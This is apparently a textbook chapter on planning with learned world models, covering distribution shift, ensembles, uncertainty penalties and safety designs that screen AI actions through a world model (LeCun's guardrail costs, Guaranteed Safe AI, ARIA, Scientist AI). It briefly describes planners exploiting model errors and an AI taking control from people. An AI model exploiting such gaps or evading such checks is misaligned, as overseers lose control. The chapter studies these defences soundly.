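Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how much a planner should search when its model is unreliable. They call the problem *planner overfitting*, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its data. If a planner considers only the policies in a set $\Pi$ and picks the one that its model rates highest, its loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

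$$\Big[J(\pi^*)-\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi)\Big]+2\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\big|J(\pi)-\hat{J}(\pi)\big|,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy of all. Adding policies to the set can reduce the first term, because the set may now include a better one. It can also increase the second, because the set may now include one that the model badly misjudges.

One way to shrink the set is to plan over a shorter horizon. Arumugam and colleagues repeated a 2015 experiment by Jiang and colleagues on randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions. The real discount factor was 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. The planner used a model learned from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. Planning with a discount factor below 0.99 gave better results in the real environment, and the best discount factor rose with the number of runs.

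They found nearly the same pattern when the planner used the full horizon but assumed that some of its future actions would be random. Under that assumption, a plan that depends on one exact sequence of mistaken predictions loses most of its predicted value. Similarly, the Doom controller's tricks became harder to find when the imagined game was noisier. The best amount of randomness fell as the model improved.

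## Distribution shift and the defences against it

The fifth premise of the argument for acting through a simulator was that the ranking of plans must hold in the situations a plan leads to, as well as in those the simulator learned from. A learned model gives a prediction for any input, even one that resembles nothing in its training data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a model trained on and those in which a planner uses it. Most defences against it keep the planner close to situations the model already covers, which also limits what the planner can discover.

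### Three ways the situation can change

A plan can lead to states missing from the training data. Suppose all of a kitchen robot's recordings show people holding a glass upright. A planner that tries random movements will also simulate tilting the glass by 60 degrees, and the model has no good basis for predicting the spill. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues measured this effect on the block-pushing task PushT in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025). Their starting model, DINO-WM, was trained on expert demonstrations and made larger errors on action sequences chosen by a planner than on the experts' own.

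A policy can also improve until it no longer behaves like the one that gathered the data. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on one policy's experience, then kept improving the policy without retraining the model. The model's error rose as the policy moved away from the original, but it rose more slowly when the model had been trained on more data from the original policy.

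Finally, the world can change after the data is recorded, so that a familiar action has a different result even if the scene looks the same. This can happen when a gripper wears down, a floor is polished, or people adapt to a policy, as when shoppers learn to wait for a discount. Some of the old recordings are then no longer accurate, whereas in the other two cases they are only incomplete.

### How errors compound

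Suppose each prediction in a rollout adds a new error of $\varepsilon$, and the motion itself multiplies any error carried over from earlier predictions by $L$. The error after $k$ steps is then

$$e_k = L\,e_{k-1}+\varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1} \qquad (L \neq 1).$$

Suppose each prediction of a glass's position adds 1 mm of error, and each step multiplies the existing error by $L$. If the errors just add up ($L=1$), the total after ten steps is 10 mm. If the glass is sliding into a corner that guides it back on course, $L$ might be 0.8, and the error never exceeds 5 mm. If the glass is starting to topple, $L$ might be 1.2, and the error reaches 26 mm after ten steps and 187 mm after twenty.

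With a learned model, $\varepsilon$ also doesn't stay constant. Once the predicted state has drifted away from the training data, each new prediction tends to be worse than the last. Janner and colleagues ran their model forward 1,000 times with the same 450-step sequence of actions, which had made a simulated one-legged robot hop. The predictions spread further and further apart and gradually lost the regular rhythm of the hops.

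They also derived a bound that separates the model's ordinary error from the effect of changing the policy. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the average share of probability that the model gives to wrong next states, in the situations that the old policy visited. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest difference in action probabilities between the old policy and the new one. With rewards of at most $r_{\max}$ and an effective horizon of $h=1/(1-\gamma)$,

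$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat{J}(\pi)-2r_{\max}\Big[\gamma h^2(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi)+2h\,\epsilon_\pi\Big].$$

The safe horizon described earlier depends on the model's worst error anywhere, which nobody can measure from recordings. Engineers can instead estimate $\epsilon_m$ from recordings kept out of training, but the bound then needs extra terms in $\epsilon_\pi$ to account for changes in the policy. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon_m$ is 0.01. If the policy hasn't changed, the simulator overestimates its value by at most 1.8 points out of a possible 10. If the new policy acts differently 1% of the time, the limit rises to 5.8 points. At 5%, the limit is 21.8 points, so the bound guarantees nothing because the overestimate can't exceed 10 anyway.

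The bound is this pessimistic because it allows for the model being completely wrong about every new action. Janner and colleagues found in their measurements that real models generalise better than that, at least to policies close to the original.

### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero trains its model on games it has played. He et al. investigated how far such a model can support planning that departs from those games. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (in which a moving cart has to keep a pole balanced), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They saved each agent at several stages of training.

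Their measure of error compares the reward that a sequence of $h$ actions really earns with the reward that the model predicts for it:

$$\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat{r}_{t+k}\;\right|$$

The model was very accurate about MuZero's own play over short horizons. Its errors grew steadily up to the longest horizons that He and colleagues tested, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, the same lengths MuZero had been trained to predict. The model was therefore not fully value-equivalent to the game even for the policy that had supplied its data.

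The researchers next took every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences in all three games and throughout training. This pattern seemed to become clearer as training went on, possibly because MuZero's play became less varied.

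To find a better policy by planning, an agent needs a model that predicts the policy will earn more before the agent has tried it. He et al. tested this by using early versions of each model to evaluate policies that the same agent learned later. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but less evident in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for a better policy to earn noticeably more.

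They then measured how these errors affect planning. To isolate the model's contribution, they removed MuZero's value network from the search and estimated the value of each new position by simulating random moves. They also ran the search with and without the policy network, which normally directs it towards promising actions. Without the policy network, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but much less well than the same search with the true simulator.

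When guided by the policy network and given enough simulations, the search outperformed the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The gain was small compared with the gain possible with the true simulator. In Breakout, the search never beat the policy network.

Guidance from the policy network saves time in any search, but in MuZero it also keeps the search where the learned model's predictions are reliable. The policy network favours actions that MuZero often takes, and the model is most accurate about those actions. He and colleagues looked at the simulated paths in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps and found smaller value errors on those from guided searches. With the true simulator, adding simulations quickly narrowed the gap between guided and unguided search, but with the learned model the gap didn't close in the same way.

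MuZero's complete search, with its value network, still did substantially better than the policy network alone in all three games, though part of that improvement may come from the value network instead of the model. The study covers only three fairly simple games without chance, and He and colleagues warn against applying its conclusions to systems with additional training signals, such as EfficientZero.

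Robot planners use the same defence when they start from an imitation policy's proposals and search only small variations of them. The drawback is that the planner will rarely try a good action that has a low probability under the policy.

### Detecting unreliable predictions

A planner could search more widely if it could identify unreliable predictions. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, define a hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what would really happen. They argue that these errors concentrate where training data are sparse, and that a program can detect them without access to the right answer. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks and trained a world model similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 of the tasks.

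A world model's predictions can go wrong in at least three ways. The model may misrepresent the scene before predicting anything. One model, given a maze it had never seen, put the agent and the goal in the right places but drew the walls of a maze from its training data. A model may also ignore the action and predict whatever usually happens next. In longer rollouts, impossible events can appear, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

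Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals, none of which needs extra training:

- **Round trip.** The program turns the predicted code $\hat{z}$ into an image, encodes that image again and measures the difference, $\lVert \hat{z}-\text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat{z}))\rVert$. A code unlike those from training tends to come back changed.
- **Instability.** The model produces each prediction by removing noise in several passes. If its estimate of the final result keeps changing between passes, the situation and action probably give it little guidance.
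- **Variation.** The program repeats the prediction from different random noise. Widely different results suggest that a longer rollout would be unreliable.

Fast motion raises all three signals even when the prediction is good, so the researchers divided each signal by the amount of movement in the scene. On 9,000 held-out clips, the absolute correlation between each signal and the quality of the predicted video was about 0.8. However, the clips showed recorded actions from the 200 familiar tasks. A planner that searches for high scores may find wrong predictions that pass all three checks.

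*MEND* (2026) describes a detector that scores separate patches of a predicted scene. The system can then adjust the suspicious patches to look more like valid states, or store the prediction for retraining. Adjustment is risky because a prediction can be more familiar without being more accurate, as with the familiar but mistaken walls in Hansen and Wang's maze.

### Ensembles

An older way to detect a lack of data is to train several models and compare their predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced a planner called PETS that uses five neural networks. Each network trains on its own random resample of the recorded data and predicts a bell curve of possible next states rather than a single state.

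Using five networks that each predict a spread of results separates randomness from uncertainty caused by a lack of data. A worn gripper may drop one glass in ten at random, and no amount of data will make a single attempt predictable. With enough recordings, all five networks will predict the same wide spread. If the robot has never gripped a wine glass by the stem, each network may predict a narrow spread centred on a different result, and more data would remove that disagreement. One network alone can't reveal this lack of data, because the spread it predicts for unfamiliar inputs is arbitrary.

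PETS makes 20 simulated copies of the robot for each candidate action sequence. In one version of the method, each copy uses one of the five networks for the whole rollout. The planner averages the copies' scores and uses the average in ordinary model predictive control with the cross-entropy method. If only one network overrates a plan, the other four lower its average score, but the planner can still choose a plan that four networks overrate.

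Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated control tasks. It matched the final performance of PPO, which has no world model, on all four in fewer than 100 trials. On one task, making a simulated two-legged animal run, it needed 125 times less experience than PPO and 8 times less than SAC, a more efficient algorithm. Ensembles of networks that predict a spread of possible outcomes did best on every task except Cart Pole. Single networks that predict one exact outcome did worst.

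Running five networks takes more compute than running one, which is a serious drawback for large video models. Hansen and Wang's third signal provides a similar warning from a single model by changing the random noise. Networks that share their training data can also make the same mistake. If the recordings contain only dry glasses and the cameras don't pick up condensation, all five networks will make the same confident prediction that a wet glass is easy to hold.

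### Short rollouts from real states

Like Dreamer, Janner and colleagues' system, MBPO, trains a policy on short imagined rollouts that start from states the program actually reached. It uses many of these rollouts instead of a few long ones.

The best length depends on a balance. The rollouts start where an older policy went, so very short ones tell the program little about where the new policy would go. Long ones collect more prediction errors. If $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error under the new policy, the gap between real and simulated value for rollouts of $k$ steps is at most

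$$2r_{\max}\Big[\gamma^{k+1}h^2\epsilon_\pi+\gamma^{k}h\,\epsilon_\pi+k\,h\,\epsilon_{m'}\Big].$$

The first two terms shrink as $k$ grows, while the last one rises. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the new policy acts differently 10% of the time. The bracket then simplifies to $10\times 0.9^k+10k\,\epsilon_{m'}$. It is smallest at 22 steps if the model error is 0.01, and at 7 steps if the error is 0.05. If the error is above 0.1, the minimum is at zero steps, which means not using the model at all.

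In tests on simulated robots, MBPO learned much faster than methods without a model. On the four-legged Ant, it matched in 300,000 steps the performance of SAC at 3 million. On the one-legged Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but the policy learned less from them than from shorter ones. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

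Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation on Hopper and found almost none. The policy's simulated and real returns were closely correlated, and in other environments the model tended to underestimate real returns. The Doom controllers that exploited their world model, by contrast, had trained in much longer imagined games.

Short rollouts remain standard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that once engineers trust the model, training often uses 5 to 20 imagined steps for each real one. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the rollouts to an estimate of where the model is reliable.

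Because MBPO uses short simulated rollouts, it relies more on the learned value function, which has to estimate all returns beyond the last simulated step. MBPO also keeps collecting real experience throughout training, so it continues to make mistakes in the real environment.

### Penalties for uncertainty

A program that can't collect new data needs another way to avoid its model's weak spots. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy from a fixed set of recordings and subtract a penalty from every predicted reward:

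$$\tilde{r}(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates how wrong the model may be about the result of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

With the right $\lambda$, a policy's penalised score never exceeds its real value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, so no state can be worth more than $r_{\max}h$. If the model assigns a share $u$ of the probability to the wrong next states, this can add at most $\gamma r_{\max}h\,u$ to the score. Setting $\lambda=\gamma r_{\max}h$ therefore subtracts at least as much at each step as the model's error can add. The robot can then choose the policy with the highest penalised score and expect at least that value, though another policy may be better.

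The guarantee requires a $u$ that never underestimates the model's error, and nobody knows how to compute one for a neural network. Yu and colleagues estimate it from the spread that their networks predict. The theoretical $\lambda$ also penalises uncertainty very heavily. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, $\lambda$ is 9, so an uncertainty of 0.12 would cancel even the largest possible reward. In practice, engineers tune $\lambda$ to a smaller value.

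The robot with the wet glass shows how the choice works. Suppose the recordings include a few wet glasses, enough for the ensemble to disagree about the middle grip:

| | Rim pinch | Middle grip |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's score | 4 | 6.8 |
| Uncertainty $u$ | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Penalised score with $\lambda=2$ | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Penalised score with $\lambda=5$ | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| True value | 4 | −1 |

Any $\lambda$ above 4 makes the robot pinch the rim, which is the right choice. But if the glass is dry and merely has an unusual shape, the middle grip may really be worth 6.8 even though the ensemble's uncertainty is just as high. The same penalty then makes the robot choose a grip worth 2.8 points less. And if the condensation doesn't raise the ensemble's uncertainty, $u$ might be 0.1 for both grips. The middle grip would then score 6.3 with $\lambda$ at 5, and the penalty would not prevent the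 accident.

MOPO outperformed earlier methods on standard tests of learning from recordings, and on two tasks where the policy had to go beyond data collected for a different task. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the same kind of penalty to real robots.

*MOReL* (2020) uses a stricter rule. It classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown, and any unknown pair ends the simulated rollout in a state called HALT, with a large negative reward. Yu and colleagues point out that their softer penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar territory, while MOReL ends the rollout at the first such step. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts in unfamiliar territory, but without the extra negative reward.

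A planner that searches before each action can include a similar penalty in its scoring. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, trained a network to compress and reconstruct the states in a world model's training data. The network reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, so the planner adds its reconstruction error to the cost of each plan. They tested this on simulated tasks with loose particles, a rope and a cloth. The table shows the average distance from the goal, where lower is better:

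| Task | No penalty | Weight 0.125 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.375 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

Some penalty helped on every task, but the best weight differed between tasks, and larger weights reduced the gain. Each result is an average over only five scenes. The headline results use the best weight for each task, so they probably overstate how well a weight chosen in advance would perform.

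### Replanning and retraining

Replanning from real observations limits compounding error, but as Jing and Boularias note, the planner still uses unreliable predictions to choose its next action.

Parthasarathy and colleagues retrained the model for the situations that planning creates. Their planner calculates how a small change to each action would alter the predicted distance to the goal, then adjusts the whole sequence to reduce that distance. This is much faster than sampling thousands of candidate sequences, but it also readily finds actions whose effects the model predicts wrongly.

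They tried two remedies. *Online World Modeling* takes a start and a goal from an expert demonstration, makes a plan, and runs that plan in the true simulator. It adds the real result to the training data, retrains the model and repeats. Sommer and Schilling repaired their model's imagined grasps in a similar way. *Adversarial World Modeling* needs no new experience. It makes small changes to recorded states and actions, choosing the changes that increase the model's error most, and trains the model to predict the original result anyway:

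$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\lVert f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\;a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the world model, $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ are the encoded states before and after action $a_t$, and $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ are the small changes.

The table shows success rates in percent. "Gradient" is the better version of the fast planner, and "sampling" is the cross-entropy method. In PointMaze the planner steers through a maze, and in Wall it has to get past a wall.

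| World model | PushT, gradient | PushT, sampling | PointMaze, gradient | PointMaze, sampling | Wall, gradient | Wall, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one plan | 54 | 78 | 24 | 90 | 10 | 74 |
| Online, one plan | 52 | 90 | 14 | 62 | 18 | 54 |
| Adversarial, one plan | 82 | 94 | 70 | 88 | 34 | 30 |
| Original, replanning | 76 | 92 | 68 | 90 | 80 | 82 |
| Online, replanning | 76 | 92 | 88 | 96 | 80 | 90 |
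| Adversarial, replanning | 92 | 92 | 94 | 98 | 94 | 94 |

(The figure of 74 comes from the original developers of DINO-WM. Parthasarathy and colleagues got only 32 when they repeated that test.)

Replanning alone raised success rates substantially, especially for the gradient planner, which went from 10% to 80% on Wall. Adversarial training raised them further in all three tasks and let the gradient planner match or beat sampling with the original model in about a tenth of the time. On PushT, both remedies also reversed the gap in prediction error, which had been higher on the planner's sequences than on the experts'.

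Online training gave less consistent results. When a sampling-based planner made a single plan, success on PointMaze fell from 90% to 62%. Online training also requires an environment where the planner can safely carry out bad plans. Adversarial training doesn't need such an environment, but it assumes that a slightly different action has nearly the same result. This is reasonable for pushing a block across a table, but less so for a gripper that holds a glass at one setting and drops it at the next.

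### When the world changes

A warning based on unfamiliarity can fail when the world changes. A floor covered in Teflon may look like any other floor, and the networks in an ensemble trained on ordinary floors may all predict that the robot's foot will stay where it lands. The robot can detect the change only by comparing its prediction with what happens.

In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues had a four-legged robot walk across memory foam and up Teflon-covered slopes, which they made even more slippery by covering the robot's feet in plastic. The robot's world model came from an engineered simulator that didn't represent the foam. The researchers assumed that the robot's goals and its way of judging progress still applied, so they retrained only the part of the model that predicts the effects of actions.

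With 15 to 30 minutes of real walking, the robot got much further on both surfaces. On one slope, the model's prediction error on a held-out trial fell from 0.076 to 0.019. The model had predicted firm footing but now predicted the slip, so the planner chose different steps. The method also roughly doubled the best rival method's results on two robot-arm tasks, inserting a peg and screwing in a table leg.

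This fast correction depended on broad training beforehand. Levy and colleagues had filled the simulated data with mistakes and recoveries as well as expert behaviour. In a simulated test of peg insertion, the full mixture gave a success rate of 90%, compared with 10% for the same amount of purely expert data. Because the value function is frozen, progress stops once that function can no longer distinguish a good real attempt from a better one.

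Sometimes the policy needs to change as well as the model. In *AdaWM*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated driving agent to turn right at a crossroads, then switched it to left turns, where other cars approach differently. Its performance dropped at first, whichever part they retrained. It recovered fastest when they updated only the world model, and more slowly with updates to only the policy or to each in turn. Their system compares how outdated the predictions and the policy are, and updates whichever matters more.

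### Caution and new competence

The penalty in MOPO makes the price of caution explicit. Let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the total discounted uncertainty that a policy meets in the simulator. The penalised score can understate a policy's real value by at most $2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$. The policy $\hat{\pi}$ with the highest penalised score therefore satisfies

$$J(\hat{\pi})\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}\big[J(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big].$$

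Suppose the policy that gathered the data is worth 6 points and encounters an uncertainty of 0.1, while a better one is worth 9 but encounters an uncertainty of 1. With $\lambda = 2$, the guaranteed result is at least 5.6 based on the old policy and at least 5 based on the better one. The planner may still find the better policy, but neither bound guarantees an improvement over the old policy's 6. If new data halved the uncertainty for the better policy, the guarantee would rise to 7.

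A planner that stays close to its data can still combine familiar steps into a plan that nobody recorded. For example, if one person's recordings show how to move a glass from a shelf to a counter, and another's show how to move it from the counter to a tray, the planner can join the two. It can also leave out the recorded mistakes, but it is much less likely to discover a new kind of grip.

Caution can even prevent a policy from matching the best behaviour in its data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance when the data include expert behaviour.

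The solution is to collect data where the model is uncertain, and the same signals can guide that search. Reversing the sign of the penalty makes the planner seek uncertainty instead of avoiding it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system for reducing emissions that first visits the states where its ensemble's predictions vary most, then plans with the resulting model.

Hansen and Wang measured what such exploration is worth. They took the ten tasks that their model had never seen and collected 50 new attempts at each, using several ways of choosing actions. After retraining, they planned with the model and scored the results from 0 to 1:

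| New data for each unseen task | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| 50 attempts without moving | 0.163 |
| 50 attempts with random actions | 0.228 |
| 50 attempts that seek uncertain predictions | 0.325 |
| 50 attempts by an expert policy | 0.362 |
| 50 attempts by a person | 0.362 |
| All of these together | 0.390 |

Data collected by seeking uncertainty gave the planner about 90% of the score it achieved with expert data. With data from random actions or standing still, the planner scored lower than with no new data. The scores are averages over only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

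All of this exploration took place in simulated environments, where failure does no harm. A walking robot can slip on Teflon for half an hour without serious consequences. But a planner that seeks uncertainty about drug doses would give patients the treatments whose effects it can predict least.

A hospital could move more gradually by changing a dose slightly, recording the result and retraining the model before the next change. Each step would stay close to the model's training data, but the method needs intermediate steps that are safe and informative. It can't help with an all-or-nothing decision, such as whether to remove an organ.

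## Safety proposals that check actions in a world model

A planner can also use its simulator to screen out dangerous actions. A hospital's system, for example, would never recommend a treatment whose predicted risk is too high. Three groups of AI researchers have proposed general safety designs based on this kind of check. LeCun's design implements it as a cost function inside the planner, Guaranteed Safe AI as a mathematical proof, and Scientist AI as a separate predictor with no goals of its own.

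### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent with six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts the results of imagined actions, and a cost module scores those results. An actor searches for the action sequence with the lowest cost. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to an action would alter the predicted cost. The agent then acts by model predictive control.

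LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, presents such systems as "steerable and safe". He expects the safety to come from guardrail costs, which engineers write in advance and training can't change. In simplified form, the agent looks for

$$\min_{a_{1:T}}\; C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}_{1:T})+\sum_i G_i(\hat{s}_{1:T}),$$

where $\hat{s}_{1:T}$ are the predicted states, $C_{\text{task}}$ measures how far they are from the goal, and each $G_i$ is a guardrail. For the kitchen robot, one guardrail might add a cost of 50 whenever the arm comes near a person's face. If a shortcut past the face lowers the task cost by 60, the robot will take it. Engineers who want a firm limit would have to rule out such plans altogether instead of adding a cost.

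In LeCun's design, guardrails apply to predicted states, so the world model has to predict everything that a guardrail measures, for every action sequence that the search might reach. The cost module also has to recognise harm in the model's compact internal representation, which critics consider the main unsolved problem in the design. When the future is uncertain, the world model can produce several predictions. But the agent would not avoid actions with uncertain outcomes unless its designers added a penalty for uncertainty, as in MOPO.

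V-JEPA 2-AC, from LeCun's group at Meta, implements the perception, the world model and the search. It has no guardrails, so its results are evidence about planning, not safety. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs in Paris, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. The company plans to develop world models with partners in manufacturing, medicine and robotics, but doesn't expect a product for about five years.

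### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that powerful AI systems need quantitative safety guarantees as well as tests, because testers can miss a dangerous input that an adversary later finds. In their framework, a verifier uses a world model to check whether the AI meets a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands.

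They define the world model as a function

$$m: S\times A \to \mathcal{P}\big(\Delta(O\times S)\big).$$

For each state and action, $m$ gives a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. The specification $\psi$ assigns each policy $\pi$ a number $\psi(\pi,m)$ between 0 and 1, such as the lowest probability of avoiding harm under any distribution in the set. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

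A set of distributions can cover behaviour that engineers can't predict. Suppose a kitchen robot's arm must never touch a person's hand while the arm is moving. The arm travels at 1 metre per second and needs 0.3 seconds and 15 cm to stop. If the model allows a hand to move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, the hand could cover 60 cm in that time. A robot that starts braking whenever a hand is within 75 cm is therefore safe in the model, whatever the person intends to do.

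This caution forces the robot to keep stopping. At 0.2 metres per second, with the same braking force, it could let a hand come within 13 cm. It could never put a glass into someone's hand, but the person could take the glass once the arm had stopped.

The world model has to include every effect that matters to the specification, for every action the policy might take. Where engineers are unsure, they make the model allow more possible outcomes, so fewer policies pass the check. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at Level 1, causal models that human experts have fully audited are at Level 3, and models formally derived from the laws of physics are at Level 4. One system can combine levels, for example by using an exact model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

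### What a proof covers

If the robot's simulator contains only dry glasses, a verifier can correctly prove that the middle grip never breaks one, but the proof gives no assurance about the wet glass on the counter. Computer security has the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by tampering with the physical hardware, which the proofs assumed would work as designed.

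They also give a simple formula for how far a guarantee reaches. If a proof covers $n$ steps and the world model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then the probability that the real system meets the specification is at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees success only 37% of the time. Raising that to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step.

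The verifier can't prove the value of $\varepsilon$ using the model alone. Engineers have to estimate it from experiments, and the estimate has to hold in the situations the policy leads to. This is especially hard if a planner searches for plans that pass the verifier, since it may find plans that pass only because of errors in the model.

### Is an adequate model available?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that researchers have no adequate model of the threats that matter most. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but only for faults in the code. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

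Biology is much harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may take years to do its damage. A simulation also needs data about its starting state, and mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Predicting the harm from misinformation would require modelling readers' minds, but developers can't foresee who will read a chatbot's answer. Dickson adds that a proof about a DNA synthesiser applies to its design, so a buyer would have to inspect the machine closely to know that it matches that design.

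Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one method among several but says that many papers substantially over-claim.

Proponents have several replies, one of which is to restrict the domain. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a body, but it wouldn't stop a new pathogen that isn't on the list. Their paper also describes a more ambitious system that judges whether any given sequence could be harmful, but this would need much of the biology that Dickson considers out of reach.

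Another reply is to use conservative bounds. Dickson criticises the hope of proving that failure is impossible, but the framework also allows an upper limit on the probability of harm. In the robot arm example, a cautious limit can replace an accurate prediction because a hand can move only so fast. There is no comparable limit on what people might do after reading advice, and if the model accounted for every possible reaction, almost no useful advice would pass.

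Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend checking the world model against observations while the system runs, as engineers do with a digital twin. If observations contradict the model, a backup controller takes over. A self-driving car can't just switch off, so its backup has to bring it to a safe stop. Monitoring helps if it detects the mismatch before any harm occurs and the backup still works in conditions that the main model got wrong. For a released virus, detection might come too late, because the first observation to contradict the model could be a sick patient.

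Their most general argument is that an AI could take control from people only by reliably carrying out complicated plans, and that if an AI can do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every action the AI might take. People might also be unable to inspect the AI's own model.

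### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

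The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a planned strand of machine learning research because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million for that strand went to tools for writing and checking proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser.

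In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can produce proofs for widely used software and hardware, including code on Android devices.

Software is an easier domain for this method because a program's code defines its behaviour much more exactly than any equation describes a patient or a market. But ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to a failure to model the physical world. Because ARIA cancelled the funding round, it will also produce less evidence about whether such models could work. Ammann hopes to return to power systems, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The programme ends in late 2027.

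### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a predictor with no goals, which they call Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. Another uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. If a separate AI agent proposes an action $a$, the predictor can estimate the risk of harm by averaging over theories $T$, weighted by how well each is supported by the data $D$:

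$$P(\text{harm}\mid a,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid a,T)$$

If the result is above a set threshold, the system blocks the action.

Suppose two theories fit a kitchen robot's recordings equally well. In the first, moisture makes no difference, and the middle grip drops a wet glass 2% of the time. In the second, moisture makes the glass slippery, and the grip drops it 40% of the time. An ordinary neural network might learn only the first theory and predict 2%. Averaging the two predictions gives 21%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would block the grip. Bengio and colleagues would handle a vague safety rule similarly, by blocking actions that break any sufficiently plausible interpretation of it.

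The guardrail's decision depends heavily on the weights. Scientist AI favours theories that are short to state, and each extra bit of length halves a theory's weight. If the slippery-glass theory needed ten more bits, its weight would fall to 1 in 1,025, the average risk would be about 2.04%, and the guardrail would allow the grip. More recordings of wet glasses would correct this, but a theory that the system never generates gets no weight.

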